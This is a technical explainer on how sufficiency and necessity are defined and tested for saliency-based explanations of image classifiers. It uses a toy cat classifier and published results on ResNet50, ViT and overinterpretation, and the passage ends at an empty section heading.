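# Sufficiency and necessity as tests of explanations for image classifiers

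## What an image explanation claims and how it is tested

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "cat", "ladybug" or "malignant lesion". Most classifiers in use are neural networks, and people can't tell why a picture got its class by reading the millions of learned numbers inside one. Explanation methods try to show why, usually by marking a region of the picture and presenting it as the part the classification depends on.

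Two experiments can check such a claim. One is to hide everything except the marked region and see whether the classifier still predicts the class. The other is to hide only the marked region and see whether the classifier stops predicting the class. Researchers call a region sufficient if it passes the first experiment and necessary if it passes the second. Both terms come from logic and the theory of causation, where they have exact meanings, and a region can pass an experiment without having the property the term suggests.

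### Labels, scores and features

The last step of a typical classifier produces a list of positive numbers, one per class, that add up to one. The label is the class with the largest number, and that number is the score, or confidence. Hiding part of an image can change the score a lot without changing the label. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) show a photograph of a washbasin that ResNet50, a widely used network, labels correctly with a score of 0.6. They found a very small set of pixels that still gets the label "washbasin" with everything else hidden, but with a score of 0.04. A score that low can still be the largest when there are a thousand classes, which is a common number. Those pixels are therefore enough to keep the label, even though the score falls by more than nine tenths.

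Features are the parts of the input that an explanation can select. Kelly and Chockler use single pixels, and mark each one 1 if it has its original value or 0 if something else covers it. Other methods use patches, which are the square tiles a vision transformer takes as input, or segments, which are connected areas of similar pixels. A feature can also be a named visual cue. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, imagine a landscape classifier whose answer "savannah" comes with the explanation "contains a zebra".

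An image has too many possible regions to test them all. A standard input of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels. Dividing it into patches of 16 by 16 pixels leaves only 196 units, but even these can form about 10^59 different regions. The regions in published papers are therefore found using some shortcut.

### From a saliency map to a region

The most common shortcut starts from a saliency map, which gives every pixel or region a number meant to show how much it matters to the output. People usually see the map as a heatmap laid over the photograph. Gradient methods compute these numbers from how much a very small change in each pixel would change the class score. Grad-CAM, which recurs throughout this literature, combines gradients with the activity of a late layer of the network. Perturbation methods hide parts of the image and record how the output changes.

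These calculations answer different questions, and a high number has no single agreed meaning. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, point out that when the classifier is a simple weighted sum of pixels, the gradient equals the weights, so every image gets the same map. Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Pixels Are Enough?* that sensitivity differs from sufficiency, observing that a pixel may strongly affect the score while another part of the image carries the same evidence. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) finds no consensus on what the maps are for. "Why husky?" and "why husky and not shih-tzu?" are different questions, and a heatmap does not indicate which one it answers.

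To test a map, you first have to turn it into a definite region, usually with a threshold. Every feature that scores above a cut-off goes into the selected region, written S, and the rest stay out. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, cut their maps at 0.5 when they use them to locate objects. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) first puts the maps of different methods on a common scale from 0 to 1 and then tries a range of cut-offs. The test result depends on the cut-off as well as the map. The 2024 paper reports that, on 20 brain scans, many standard methods gave small regions that preserved the output at cut-offs below 0.1. Above 0.1, only masks optimised for the purpose consistently did so.

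### Faithful or merely plausible

The standard distinction between plausible and faithful explanations comes from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), who wrote about language systems in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An explanation is plausible to the degree that it convinces people, and faithful to the degree that it accurately represents how the model reached its output. Anyone can look at a heatmap and see whether it falls on the cat, but that checks only whether the explanation is plausible, so faithfulness has to be tested separately. Jacovi and Goldberg hold that human judgement has no place in that test, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

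An explanation can have either of these properties without the other. Dabkowski and Gal describe a dataset in which "polar bear" is the only class with snow in its pictures. A classifier could label that class perfectly by detecting snow alone. A heatmap highlighting the snow would then be faithful but look like a mistake, while a neat outline of the bear would look right but be misleading.

People may wrongly trust a saliency map of a medical image because it highlights a tumour. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared seven saliency methods on a classifier of breast MRI scans. In the malignant case they display, every method designed to explain a particular class highlighted the lesion. To test the maps, they removed image patches in the order each map ranked them and tracked the model's confidence, which should fall quickly if the top patches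 matter. Across the test set, average confidence over the whole removal process was 0.336 for the best two methods, about 0.45 for the worst, and 0.512 when patches were removed in random order. Grad-CAM was one of the best two, even though its map of the lesion was more diffuse than the others.

The classifier in that study was right only 57% of the time, which limits how far the ranking applies to better models. This low accuracy doesn't undermine the idea of the test, because an explanation is faithful if it accurately describes what the model does, even when the model's diagnosis is wrong.

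In a larger experiment, reported in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) collected 633,000 ratings of explanations from 24 people and trained a program to predict them. When they used the program to pick the explanation people would like best for each image, a standard measure of faithfulness rose from 0.0579 to 0.0627. They read this as evidence that pleasing people need not reduce faithfulness. It is at least as good evidence that preference and faithfulness are only weakly related. When they built maps to maximise predicted preference alone, the maps included invented zones of interest and omitted others.

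None of this measures faithfulness directly. Researchers rely on substitutes, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, notes that different substitutes may capture different aspects of faithfulness. Even short definitions of the term vary. Poolpol and colleagues require that a map identify all the regions that substantially influence the output and no others. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), an audit of mammography classifiers, considers whether a map marks the pixels the classifier uses. A map that marks half of what the classifier uses fails the first definition but could well pass the second.

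### The retention test and the removal test

The most direct way to test an explanation is to intervene on the image. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) argues that because a map is a claim about causes, it must hold up when the image is changed.

A classifier built for 50,176 pixels needs a value for every one of them, so pixels cannot simply be deleted from an image. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020), a survey that brings 26 explanation methods into one framework, starts from the observation that most models require all their features, so removal always has to be simulated. The values that replace the hidden pixels are called the fill. The fill may be black, the mean colour, a blurred copy of the image or newly generated content, and the choice can change the result.

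Both tests can be written as short formulas once a fill is chosen. Let x be the original image, a the fill, and s the classifier's score for the class being explained. Let M be a mask that is 1 at every pixel in the selected region S and 0 elsewhere. Multiplication is pixel by pixel.

Retention test: s(M·x + (1 − M)·a)

Removal test: s((1 − M)·x + M·a)

In the retention test, pixels inside S keep their original values and pixels outside S take the fill values. S passes if the score stays close to its original value or, in an often weaker version, if the label stays the same. In the removal test, the pixels inside S take the fill values and the rest stay unchanged. S passes if the score drops sharply or the label changes.

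The tests have many names. Fong and Vedaldi call them the preservation game and the deletion game. An algorithm searches for the smallest region that must be kept to preserve the classifier's score, or deleted to lower it. Dabkowski and Gal define a "smallest sufficient region", which is enough for a confident classification on its own, and a "smallest destroying region", whose removal prevents one. In their example, a photograph of seals, the smallest sufficient region shows only part of one animal's face with its whiskers. A person would struggle to recognise it, yet the classifier is over 90% confident. The smallest destroying region is much larger because it has to remove all the evidence of seals.

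The removal test also needs a baseline, since covering any large area of a photograph may lower the score. The mammography audit measures how far the score drops when the lesion is filled in from the surrounding tissue, then subtracts the average drop for up to five regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. Kuturin and colleagues, whose classifier detects AI-generated photographs, compare each map with random noise, a blob in the centre and an outline of the edges in the picture, all made without using the classifier. Twelve of their seventeen maps beat a random map on locally edited photographs, and eight did on fully generated ones. The researchers do not call the successful maps faithful, because each had passed only one test with one kind of fill.

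### A cat with two routes to its label

A toy classifier shows why one test cannot stand in for the other. Suppose it looks for four cues: ears (A), nose (B), tail (C) and paws (D). It outputs "cat" when ears and nose are both visible, or when tail and paws are both visible:

f = (A and B) or (C and D)

The image shows all four cues. Suppose also that the fill is ideal, so that hiding a cue makes it count as absent and changes nothing else. A saliency method gives the ears 0.9, the nose 0.8, the tail 0.3 and the paws 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, the selected region is {A, B}, the ears and nose.

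| Picture given to the classifier | A and B | C and D | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, all cues visible | true | true | cat |
| Retention test: keep {A, B}, hide the rest | true | false | cat |
| Removal test: hide {A, B}, keep the rest | false | true | cat |
| Everything hidden | false | false | not cat |

The retention test succeeds because the ears and nose alone are enough for "cat", and the last row shows that the fill does not produce this label on its own. (Under Kelly and Chockler's definition, the explanation is the empty set if a fully hidden image keeps the original class.) The removal test fails because the tail and paws still complete the other route to "cat" when the ears and nose are covered, so the region is sufficient for the class but not necessary.

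Both results are correct, and they do not conflict. But a sentence such as "the classifier labels the image a cat because of the ears and nose" can mislead readers. Many would infer that covering the animal's face would change the label, which is false. They might also infer that the tail and paws play no part, which the retention test did not measure.

Real images often contain several pieces of evidence for the same label. In *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, some patients' brain scans showed several haemorrhages. Regions optimised to preserve the model's output marked one or two of the haemorrhages but never all of them. Regions optimised so that hiding them would remove the evidence included at least part of every haemorrhage. A doctor who assumed that the first kind of region showed everything the model had found would miss some of the bleeding.

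The cat example has only four cues, a known rule and a harmless fill. Even there, "sufficient" leaves open what else the picture may contain, and "necessary" can refer to several properties, and {A, B} can have one but lack another. With a real network, the rule is unknown and the fill is rarely harmless. What researchers show when they report that a region is sufficient or necessary depends on the definition they state, the region their algorithm finds and the score they use to judge it, and these can concern different properties. Definitional drift occurs when the property claimed for a method is replaced by a different one with the same name. It can happen at any step between the definition and the reported score, and the shared name makes it easy to overlook.

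## Sufficiency: the region is enough for the classification

Definitions of sufficiency differ mainly in what the pixels outside the region may contain. The retention test uses one chosen fill for those pixels. The strictest definition requires the classifier to output the same class whatever they contain.

In the cat example, the choice of definition makes no difference. {A, B} keeps the label "cat" whether the tail and paws are visible or hidden, and {C, D} keeps it whatever happens to the face. These two are the minimal sufficient sets, because one cue from either pair is not enough for the label. {A, B, C} is sufficient but not minimal, and {A, C} is not sufficient. With real classifiers, a region can be sufficient under one definition but not under another.

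### Conditions on the rest of the picture

Let x(S, z) be the image that takes its pixels from the original image x inside the region S and from another source z everywhere else.

The strictest condition comes from logic-based research on explanation, where a region that meets it is an abductive explanation, or prime implicant. In Kelly and Chockler's statement of it, S must be minimal and must satisfy

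label(x(S, z)) = label(x) for every z

Here z ranges over every combination of values that the pixels can take, including random noise and photographs of other things. For a region showing a cat's face to be sufficient, the classifier would have to output "cat" even if dogs filled the rest of the image.

Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, describe a more limited form, which they call robust, that covers only those z within a small distance of the original image. This suits safety-critical systems, where people worry that a slight disturbance might change the label. But it doesn't test whether the region is enough on its own, because the rest of the image barely changes. If no disturbance of that size can change the label, even an empty region counts as sufficient in this sense.

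Probabilistic sufficiency tolerates some exceptions:

Pr[label(x(S, Z)) = label(x)] ≥ 1 − δ

Z is now drawn at random from a distribution D that somebody has to choose, such as the distribution of natural photographs, restricted to cases that match x inside S. With δ = 0.05, the label must stay the same at least 95% of the time. Bassan and colleagues place Anchors, a well-known method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2018, in this category. An anchor is a rule about some of the features, and its precision is the share of inputs satisfying the rule that get the same label as x.

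*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* uses the average score in place of the label. With absolute difference as the measure of distance, S is ε-sufficient if

|E[s(x(S, Z))] − s(x)| ≤ ε

where E is the average over a reference distribution for the hidden pixels. For a classifier whose score is always exactly 1 or 0, the average score is just the probability of keeping the label, and this condition becomes the probabilistic one with δ = ε.

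The weakest-looking condition is the retention test itself, with a single fill a:

label(x(S, a)) = label(x)

Kelly and Chockler call a minimal region of this kind a single-context sufficient explanation. A context is one possible state of the image, and the only one that matters here is the fully hidden image, into which S is restored. Their definition is simplified from Joseph Halpern's account of causal explanation. Bassan and colleagues call such a region a baseline sufficient reason, whether or not it is minimal.

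### Which conditions imply which

If a region keeps the label for every z, it also keeps it with any particular fill and with probability 1 under any distribution. None of the converses holds. We can see why by adding a fifth cue to the toy classifier, a dog's muzzle (E), which prevents the classifier from assigning the label.

f = ((A and B) or (C and D)) and not E

The photograph still shows all four cat cues and no muzzle. The table tests the ears and nose, {A, B}.

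| Condition | Rest of the picture | Result for {A, B} |
|---|---|---|
| Every value | anything, including a muzzle | fails |
| Probabilistic, δ = 0.05 | household photographs, with a muzzle in 1 of 100 | passes (0.99) |
| Probabilistic, δ = 0.05 | dog-show photographs, with a muzzle in 60 of 100 | fails (0.40) |
| One fill | a plain fill that triggers no cue | passes |
| One fill | a dark fill that triggers the muzzle cue | fails |

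A region can be probabilistically sufficient, or succeed with one fill, without being sufficient for every value. The last four rows also show that neither of these two weaker conditions implies the other. The classification can stay the same with a plain fill but change with most dog-show photographs, and it can change with a dark fill but stay the same with nearly all household photographs. Probabilistic sufficiency guarantees success with a given fill only if that fill has a probability greater than δ under D, and a uniform black or grey rectangle has a probability of practically zero among natural photographs.

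The average score doesn't have a clear place in the order either. Suppose a classifier with two classes gives the original image a score of 0.6. With S fixed and the rest of the image random, the score is 1 in 60% of cases and 0 in the others. The average matches the original score, yet the label changes in 40% of cases. Now suppose the original score is 0.99 and the score with S fixed is 0.55 however the rest is filled in. The label never changes, so S meets the strictest condition, but the average is 0.44 below the original score.

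In the muzzle example, the region must include the fifth cue to guarantee the label for every value of the other cues. {A, B, E} works because it fixes the absence of a muzzle along with the ears and nose. In a real photograph a muzzle could appear almost anywhere, so a region with this guarantee may have to cover most of the picture, including parts where there is nothing to see. This is probably why the condition has had little success with images. In *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026) considered requiring the label to hold regardless of the other pixels, but rejected this as much less intuitive. They cite the results of applying Anchors to images as evidence, although Anchors requires only that the label hold with high probability.

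A region that passes for every fill value always contains a minimal region for a single fill value, as {A, B, E} contains {A, B}. Kelly and Chockler state the reverse in their lemma, that the region for every value lies inside the region for one. The muzzle example is a counterexample to the lemma as printed.

### Showing more of the image can lose the class

One might expect a region that passes alone to keep passing as more of the original photograph comes back. No new content enters the picture, only pixels that were there when the classifier first gave the label. Formally, the expectation is that

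label(x(S ∪ W, a)) = label(x) for every set W of further pixels

A monotonic classifier has this property, and so does the original cat example, where another visible cue can only help. Kelly and Chockler show that image classifiers do not have it. ResNet50 labels one of their photographs "ladybug" with a score of 0.46, and it gives the same label when all but a small set of pixels is hidden. Adding a few more pixels from the photograph (10 according to a caption, 20 according to the text) changes the label to "adolescent newt". When the whole photograph is restored, the label is "ladybug" again.

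A retention test can therefore show that certain pixels are enough for "ladybug" with one fill everywhere else, but not that the classifier will answer "ladybug" whenever it sees them, even within the same photograph. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* defines a stronger condition, in which a region S is ε-super-sufficient if S and every larger set containing it are ε-sufficient. Testing this directly requires testing every larger set, which is infeasible for pixels.

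### Sufficiency over other images

Dasgupta and colleagues define sufficiency without hiding anything. Their definition concerns other inputs to which the same explanation applies. If "contains a zebra" explains why one landscape is "savannah", then other landscapes with a zebra should also be "savannah", including one whose own explanation happens to be "contains a baobab tree". The local sufficiency of an explanation is the probability of this:

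Pr[label(x′) = label(x)], for x′ drawn from the images to which x's explanation applies

Sufficiency differs from consistency, which compares only images that receive the same explanation. For example, a landscape that contains a zebra but is explained by its baobab counts towards the sufficiency of "contains a zebra", but not its consistency.

For anchors, Dasgupta and colleagues show that local sufficiency equals precision. More generally, if an explanation applies to every image that matches x inside S, their measure is the probabilistic condition with D set to the distribution of real inputs. The advantage is that the classifier is run only on real images, not on photographs with a region greyed out. The result also depends on where people use the classifier. For an animal recogniser, an explanation that ignores marsupials may be nearly perfect in North America but poor in Australia.

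This test requires a way to tell whether an explanation applies to another image. That is easy for "contains a zebra" but hard for a heatmap, so Dasgupta and colleagues decline to assess the sufficiency of feature-importance methods. If the explanation is a set of exact pixel values, hardly any other photograph will share them, and the region scores perfectly by default because there is nothing to compare it with. Dasgupta and colleagues prove more generally that nobody can verify faithfulness from samples unless the explanations compress the data, with many inputs sharing each one.

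### Keeping the label or keeping the confidence

Sufficiency also depends on whether the region must preserve only the label or its score too. This choice is separate from what fills the rest of the picture. The washbasin region, for example, keeps the label, but the score falls from 0.6 to 0.04.

Kelly and Chockler introduce δ-confident explanations to exclude such cases. The region must keep the label and reach at least δ times the original score, so δ here is not a tolerated rate of exceptions. The washbasin region qualifies only for δ up to about 0.07. Kelly and Chockler warn that accepting a much lower confidence may produce low-quality explanations.

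Two other rules are in use. The ε-sufficiency condition limits how far the region's score can be from the original score in either direction, so a region that raises the score too far also fails. The earlier work on sufficient input subsets, described below, uses an absolute threshold τ that does not depend on the image. The table shows the result of each rule for the washbasin, with a single fill. The second region, a larger one that Kelly and Chockler extract from the same photograph, scores 0.757, more than the whole image.

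| Rule | Score required | Region scoring 0.04 | Region scoring 0.757 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same label | highest of all classes | passes | passes |
| Share of original, δ = 0.5 | at least 0.30 | fails | passes |
| Distance from original, ε = 0.1 | 0.50 to 0.70 | fails | fails |
| Absolute threshold, τ = 0.9 | at least 0.90 | not applicable | not applicable |

The last rule gives no result because it covers only images that reach the threshold when fully visible. This limits the study of sufficiency to confident predictions, although users often most want explanations for uncertain ones.

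### Why exact search is out of reach

Checking whether a region passes with one fill takes a single run of the classifier. Checking that it is minimal can take far more runs, because a region of 50 pixels has about 10^15 smaller subsets, and any of them might pass.

Chockler and colleagues prove that deciding whether a given region is a minimal sufficient one is co-NP-complete. A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short proof, which here is a smaller region that is also sufficient. "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any in co-NP. No known method solves such problems in a time that stays manageable as they grow.

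The proof turns a logical formula into a classifier. Each feature is a variable in the formula, and it is true when visible. The output is 1 if either the formula is true or all features are visible, but not both. If no assignment makes the formula true, the output is 1 only when all features are visible, so the full set of features is a minimal sufficient set. If some assignment does make it true, the full set is not a minimal sufficient set. When that assignment leaves a feature hidden, its visible features form a smaller sufficient set. When it leaves none hidden, the output for the full image is 0, so the full set is not sufficient. A fast test for minimal sufficiency would therefore also be a fast test for whether a formula can be true, which is a classic hard problem.

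Non-monotonicity makes it hard to confirm that a region S is minimal. With a monotonic classifier, a region that doesn't produce the label still won't produce it after losing more pixels. You could therefore confirm that S is minimal by removing one pixel at a time, putting each back before removing the next, and checking that the label disappears every time. A region of fifty pixels would take fifty runs. Logic-based methods rely on such shortcuts, but Kelly and Chockler object that the assumptions behind them don't hold for image classifiers.

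A minimal region isn't necessarily the smallest one, since an image may have one minimal region of 40 pixels and another of 400. Bassan and colleagues study how hard it is to find the region with the fewest features in neural networks built from ReLUs, a common type of unit. The problem is NP-complete with one fixed fill and harder still under the probabilistic and robust conditions. With one fixed fill or under the probabilistic condition, even guaranteeing a region within a factor n^(1−ε) of the smallest is NP-hard for any ε above zero, where n is the number of features. Returning the whole image already guarantees a factor of n.

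These are worst-case results, and Bassan and colleagues note that they do not directly apply to the running time of heuristic methods. They avoid the problem by training the classifier to produce a region along with its label. Each training image goes through the network twice. The first pass gives a label and a region, and the second uses the same image with everything outside that region replaced. Training penalises the network for changing its label on the second pass and for producing a large region. They report that the regions are concise and faithful and that the classifier loses little accuracy. However, the method does not help explain a classifier that already exists.

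### How the search works in practice

*What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) presents an early search method for existing classifiers. It defines a sufficient input subset as a minimal set of features that keeps the score at or above a threshold τ when every other feature is replaced with the average value over the data. The algorithm, backward selection, repeatedly hides whichever remaining feature lowers the score least, until all are hidden. It then restores features in reverse order until the score reaches τ again.

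In the original cat example, hiding any one cue leaves the label "cat" intact, so suppose the algorithm hides the ears first. It hides the nose next, because the nose contributes nothing without the ears, while hiding the tail or paws would now lose the label. It then hides the tail, followed by the paws. Working backwards, it restores the paws and then the tail, and "cat" returns, so the first sufficient subset is {C, D}, the tail and paws. It hides that pair permanently and starts again with the remaining cues, which gives {A, B}, the ears and nose. With both pairs hidden the label is gone, so it stops.

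The method finds both routes, which is a clear advantage over one that reports a single region, but the subsets it finds cannot overlap. If the second route were nose and tail, {A, B} and {B, C} would both be minimal sufficient sets, but hiding either pair would also hide the nose, so the method could not find the other.

Carter and colleagues also encountered non-monotonicity. The score can fall below τ and recover as more pixels are removed, so they let the search run to the end instead of stopping at the first failure. They can guarantee that no single feature can be dropped from the resulting region without making it insufficient, but dropping several at once might still leave a sufficient region.

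The number of classifier runs that backward selection needs grows with the square of the number of pixels, reaching about four billion for one 299 by 299 image. ReX, a tool built by Chockler and colleagues, needs far fewer. It splits the image at random into four rectangles, tests the combinations, and splits the ones that keep the label into smaller pieces. After twenty random starts, it averages the results into a ranking of pixels. Then it adds pixels to a blank image in ranked order until the original label comes back. This takes about six seconds per image on ResNet50. The resulting set of pixels is always sufficient, because ReX stops only when the label returns, but it is not always minimal.

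### How large sufficient regions are

That last step works with any ranking, so it can be used to compare tools by the size of the regions they lead to. Kelly and Chockler compared ReX, Grad-CAM and LIME this way. LIME divides the image into segments and fits a simple model to the classifier's responses as segments are removed. Averaged over three classifiers and three collections of photographs, ReX needed 2,173 pixels, about 4% of the image, and LIME needed about 7,037, or 14%. Grad-CAM needed about 2,561 pixels (5%) on ResNet50 and 30,465 (61%) on Swin, a vision transformer.

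Chockler and colleagues made a similar comparison with other classifiers. These are their average sizes for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes:

| Ranking | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 2.9% | 16.9% |
| LIME | 6.5% | 4.9% | 22.5% |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 3.4% | 62.8% |

ResNet50 and ConvNeXt are convolutional networks, while ViT and Swin are transformers. Grad-CAM takes its information from the last convolutional layer, so its trouble with both transformers is not very surprising. Kelly and Chockler conclude that ReX and LIME escape this dependence on architecture. That is hard to accept without qualification, because in the later figures the regions from ReX are five times as large on ViT as on ResNet50. Chockler and colleagues report that their explanations average 3% to 5% of the image, which fits the two convolutional networks,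 but on ViT the averages for ReX ranged from 14% to 22% across four collections. ViT may need more of the image, or it may be more disrupted by the black fill, and region size alone is not enough to tell which.

The comparison is fairer within one classifier. If two rankings both recover the label but one does it with half the pixels, the other includes pixels that this classifier could do without. But the test stops as soon as the label returns, whatever the score, so it favors regions like the washbasin's. It also scores a ranking only by how few pixels it takes to recover the label. A tool that ranked the tail first and the ears second would do badly on the cat, even though each cue belongs to a sufficient pair.

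### Sufficient regions that mean nothing to people

Many very small sufficient regions look like scattered dots. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, studied such regions on CIFAR-10, which contains 32 by 32 pixel images in ten classes. For three kinds of network, the average sufficient subset covered less than 5% of the image, or about 50 pixels, even with τ set at 0.99. They call it overinterpretation when a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in pixels that show nothing recognisable.

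Four people classified 100 such images with 5% of the pixels visible, and their average accuracy was 19.2%. Guessing would give 10%, and people get roughly 94% right on full images. The networks classified the same kind of image about as accurately as complete ones, and with slightly more confidence on average. On ImageNet, the Inception v3 network needed an average of 9% of the image to reach a score of 0.9, and those pixels often lay outside the object. For a pizza they were on the plate and the table, and for a traffic light they were in the sky.

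Neural networks are often overconfident, and an image that is 95% blank is unlike anything in their training data, so these results could be an artefact. To test this, Carter and colleagues trained new networks from scratch on only the 5% subsets and tested them on subsets of unseen images. A ResNet18 trained this way reached 94.96% accuracy, against 95.17% for one trained and tested on full images. With 5% of pixels chosen at random, accuracy was 51.27%. The subsets also worked for networks with a different architecture from the one that selected them. On ImageNet, Inception v3 trained on 10% of the pixels reached 71.4%, compared with about 77% for the standard version on full images. Carter and colleagues conclude that the subsets contain real statistical patterns of the dataset, which a network can use without learning what the objects look like.

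The random-pixel result is good evidence for part of this, because nobody selected those pixels and they still allow five times the accuracy of guessing. The near-perfect results are harder to interpret, because a trained network chose which pixels to keep, and its choice may itself reveal the class. Carter and colleagues guarded against leaking the true class by selecting pixels for the class that the network predicted. The selection could still leak the prediction, and their own figures suggest that it does. A ResNet20 reaches 92.5% accuracy when trained on full images, but 94.9% when trained on the 5% pixel subsets that a ResNet18 selected, which is close to the ResNet18's own accuracy. It is hard to see how a network could do better with a twentieth of the pixels unless the selection carried information about the ResNet18's prediction.

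None of this affects the narrower finding that the original networks classify these subsets with at least 99% confidence. Scattered dots that look meaningless can still accurately indicate what is enough for the classification under a given fill, and Carter and colleagues argue that explanation methods should show them.

They also found that the regions grew when they averaged the predictions of several networks, or when they blanked out a random fifth of the pixels during training and testing. They take larger regions as a sign of less overinterpretation, since people classify larger regions more accurately. For ResNet18, blanking out pixels lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 95.2% to 94.2%, but raised it from 75.1% to 80.4% on images with added noise, blur and similar damage.

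They suggest that averaging helps because separately trained networks rely on different pixels. One ResNet18 classified its own 5% pixel subsets with 94.8% accuracy. A second ResNet18, trained on the same data from a different random start, reached 25.8% on those subsets.

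## Necessity: several properties that share a name

In ordinary use, one thing is necessary for another if the second never occurs without the first. An image region can pass the removal test without being necessary in this sense. For example, the cat's ears and tail pass the test together, although the classifier can do without either one as long as the other remains. Researchers also use "necessary", or a related word, for at least four other properties, and a region can have some of these but not others.

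### Five definitions applied to the cat

Let R be everything in the image outside the region S. Then x(R, a) is the image with S covered by the fill a and R unchanged.

**Removal.** A necessary explanation, as Kelly and Chockler define it, is a minimal region S for which

label(x(R, a)) ≠ label(x)

In the cat example, S must break both routes to the label, so it needs a cue from each. The minimal sets are {A, C}, {A, D}, {B, C} and {B, D}. Testing one region takes one run of the classifier, but confirming that it is minimal is co-NP-complete, as it is for sufficient regions. Kelly and Chockler prove this by swapping "visible" with "hidden" and "same label" with "different label", which turns one problem into the other.

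**Contrast.** A contrastive explanation is a minimal region S for which

label(x(R, z)) ≠ label(x) for some z

The pixels in S may now take any values, and S qualifies if at least one choice of values changes the classification. Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, call such a set a necessary reason. Each cue in the cat example is either visible or hidden, so hiding a visible cue is the only way to change it, and the minimal sets are the same four.

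**Comprehensiveness.** This is the amount by which the score falls when S is hidden:

s(x) − s(x(R, a))

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) traces comprehensiveness to DeYoung and colleagues, who used it on text and deleted the selected words. Higher values count as better, but there is no threshold, so comprehensiveness can be used to compare regions but not, by itself, to show that any of them is necessary.

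**Return to baseline.** *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* calls S ε-necessary if hiding it leaves the classifier about as uninformed as hiding the entire image:

|E[s(x(R, Z))] − E[s(Z)]| ≤ ε

Z is drawn from a reference distribution, so the second term is the average score when the whole photograph is replaced. In the cat example with the harmless fill, this baseline is 0.

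**Membership in every sufficient set.** *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) calls a feature necessary if every minimal sufficient set contains it. Sufficiency here has its strictest meaning, so it must hold for every value of the other features. The cat's two minimal sufficient sets, {A, B} and {C, D}, share no cue, so none is necessary in this sense.

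The table applies all five to several regions of the cat, with a score of 1 for "cat" and 0 otherwise. It leaves minimality aside. In the last row, a set passes if every cue in it belongs to every sufficient set.

| Definition | {A} | {A, B} | {A, C} | All four cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| Contrast | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| Comprehensiveness | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
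| Return to baseline, ε = 0.1 | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| In every sufficient set | fails | fails | fails | fails |

The ears and tail have the first four properties in the table but not the last, which is the closest of the five to the everyday meaning of "necessity".

### At least one of these

If a condition with several parts is necessary, each part is necessary too. In the notation of *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021), x is necessary for y if y implies x. Suppose "the ears and the tail are both visible" were necessary for "cat". Then every picture labelled "cat" would show both the ears and the tail, so each cue would be necessary alone. But the classifier still outputs "cat" when only the ears or only the tail is hidden. The conjunction therefore can't be a necessary condition, even though {A, C} passes the removal test.

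What is necessary is the disjunction: at least one of the two must be visible. If both are hidden, neither route can be completed. Darwiche and Ji read their necessary reasons in exactly this way, as lists joined by "or", whereas they join the members of a sufficient reason by "and". The same reading of the cat's four minimal sets gives

(A or C) and (A or D) and (B or C) and (B or D)

which is just another way of writing the classifier's rule.

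Watson and colleagues build the "or" into their measure. They define the necessity of a single factor as the probability that it holds, given the outcome, and the necessity of a set as the probability, given the outcome, that at least one member holds. Seven of the sixteen combinations of the four cues produce "cat". If all sixteen are equally likely, the ears alone have a necessity of 5/7, because they are visible in five of the seven. The ears and tail are both visible in only three, so requiring both would lower the score to 3/7. At least one of them is visible in all seven, so the set has a necessity of 1.

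Heatmaps are easy to misread here. Suppose a classifier stops labeling a scan "malignant" when a lesion and a hospital's scale marker are both hidden, but not when only one is. The marker is then enough to keep the diagnosis with the lesion covered, given the rest of the scan. A doctor might wrongly conclude from the heatmap that the classifier weighs the lesion in combination with the marker.

That last condition matters because the removal test leaves everything outside S visible. For a monotonic classifier this makes no difference. If hiding S alone removes the label, hiding more of the picture won't bring it back, so "at least one of these" holds for every partly hidden version of the picture.

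This may not hold for real networks. In the ladybug photograph, the classifier outputs "ladybug" when only a small sufficient region is visible, but not when a few extra pixels are visible too. Hiding everything except that region and those pixels therefore loses the label, so the large hidden area passes the removal test. But hiding the extra pixels as well brings the label back, so the classifier can produce it with none of the large area visible. The same is true of any minimal region inside that area that passes the test.

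The ladybug also shows that enlarging a region can make it fail. With a monotonic classifier, adding pixels to S can only help it pass. The safest choice is then the whole photograph, which passes whenever a fully hidden image gets a different label. Comprehensiveness likewise can only rise as S grows if revealing more pixels never lowers the score. A removal result therefore means little without some limit on the region's size. Kelly and Chockler require minimality, and *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* limits the number of features when it searches for a region. The latter also defines a super-necessary region as one that stays ε-necessary however much is added to it. The ladybug shows that this condition is stricter than ε-necessity.

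### Redundant evidence

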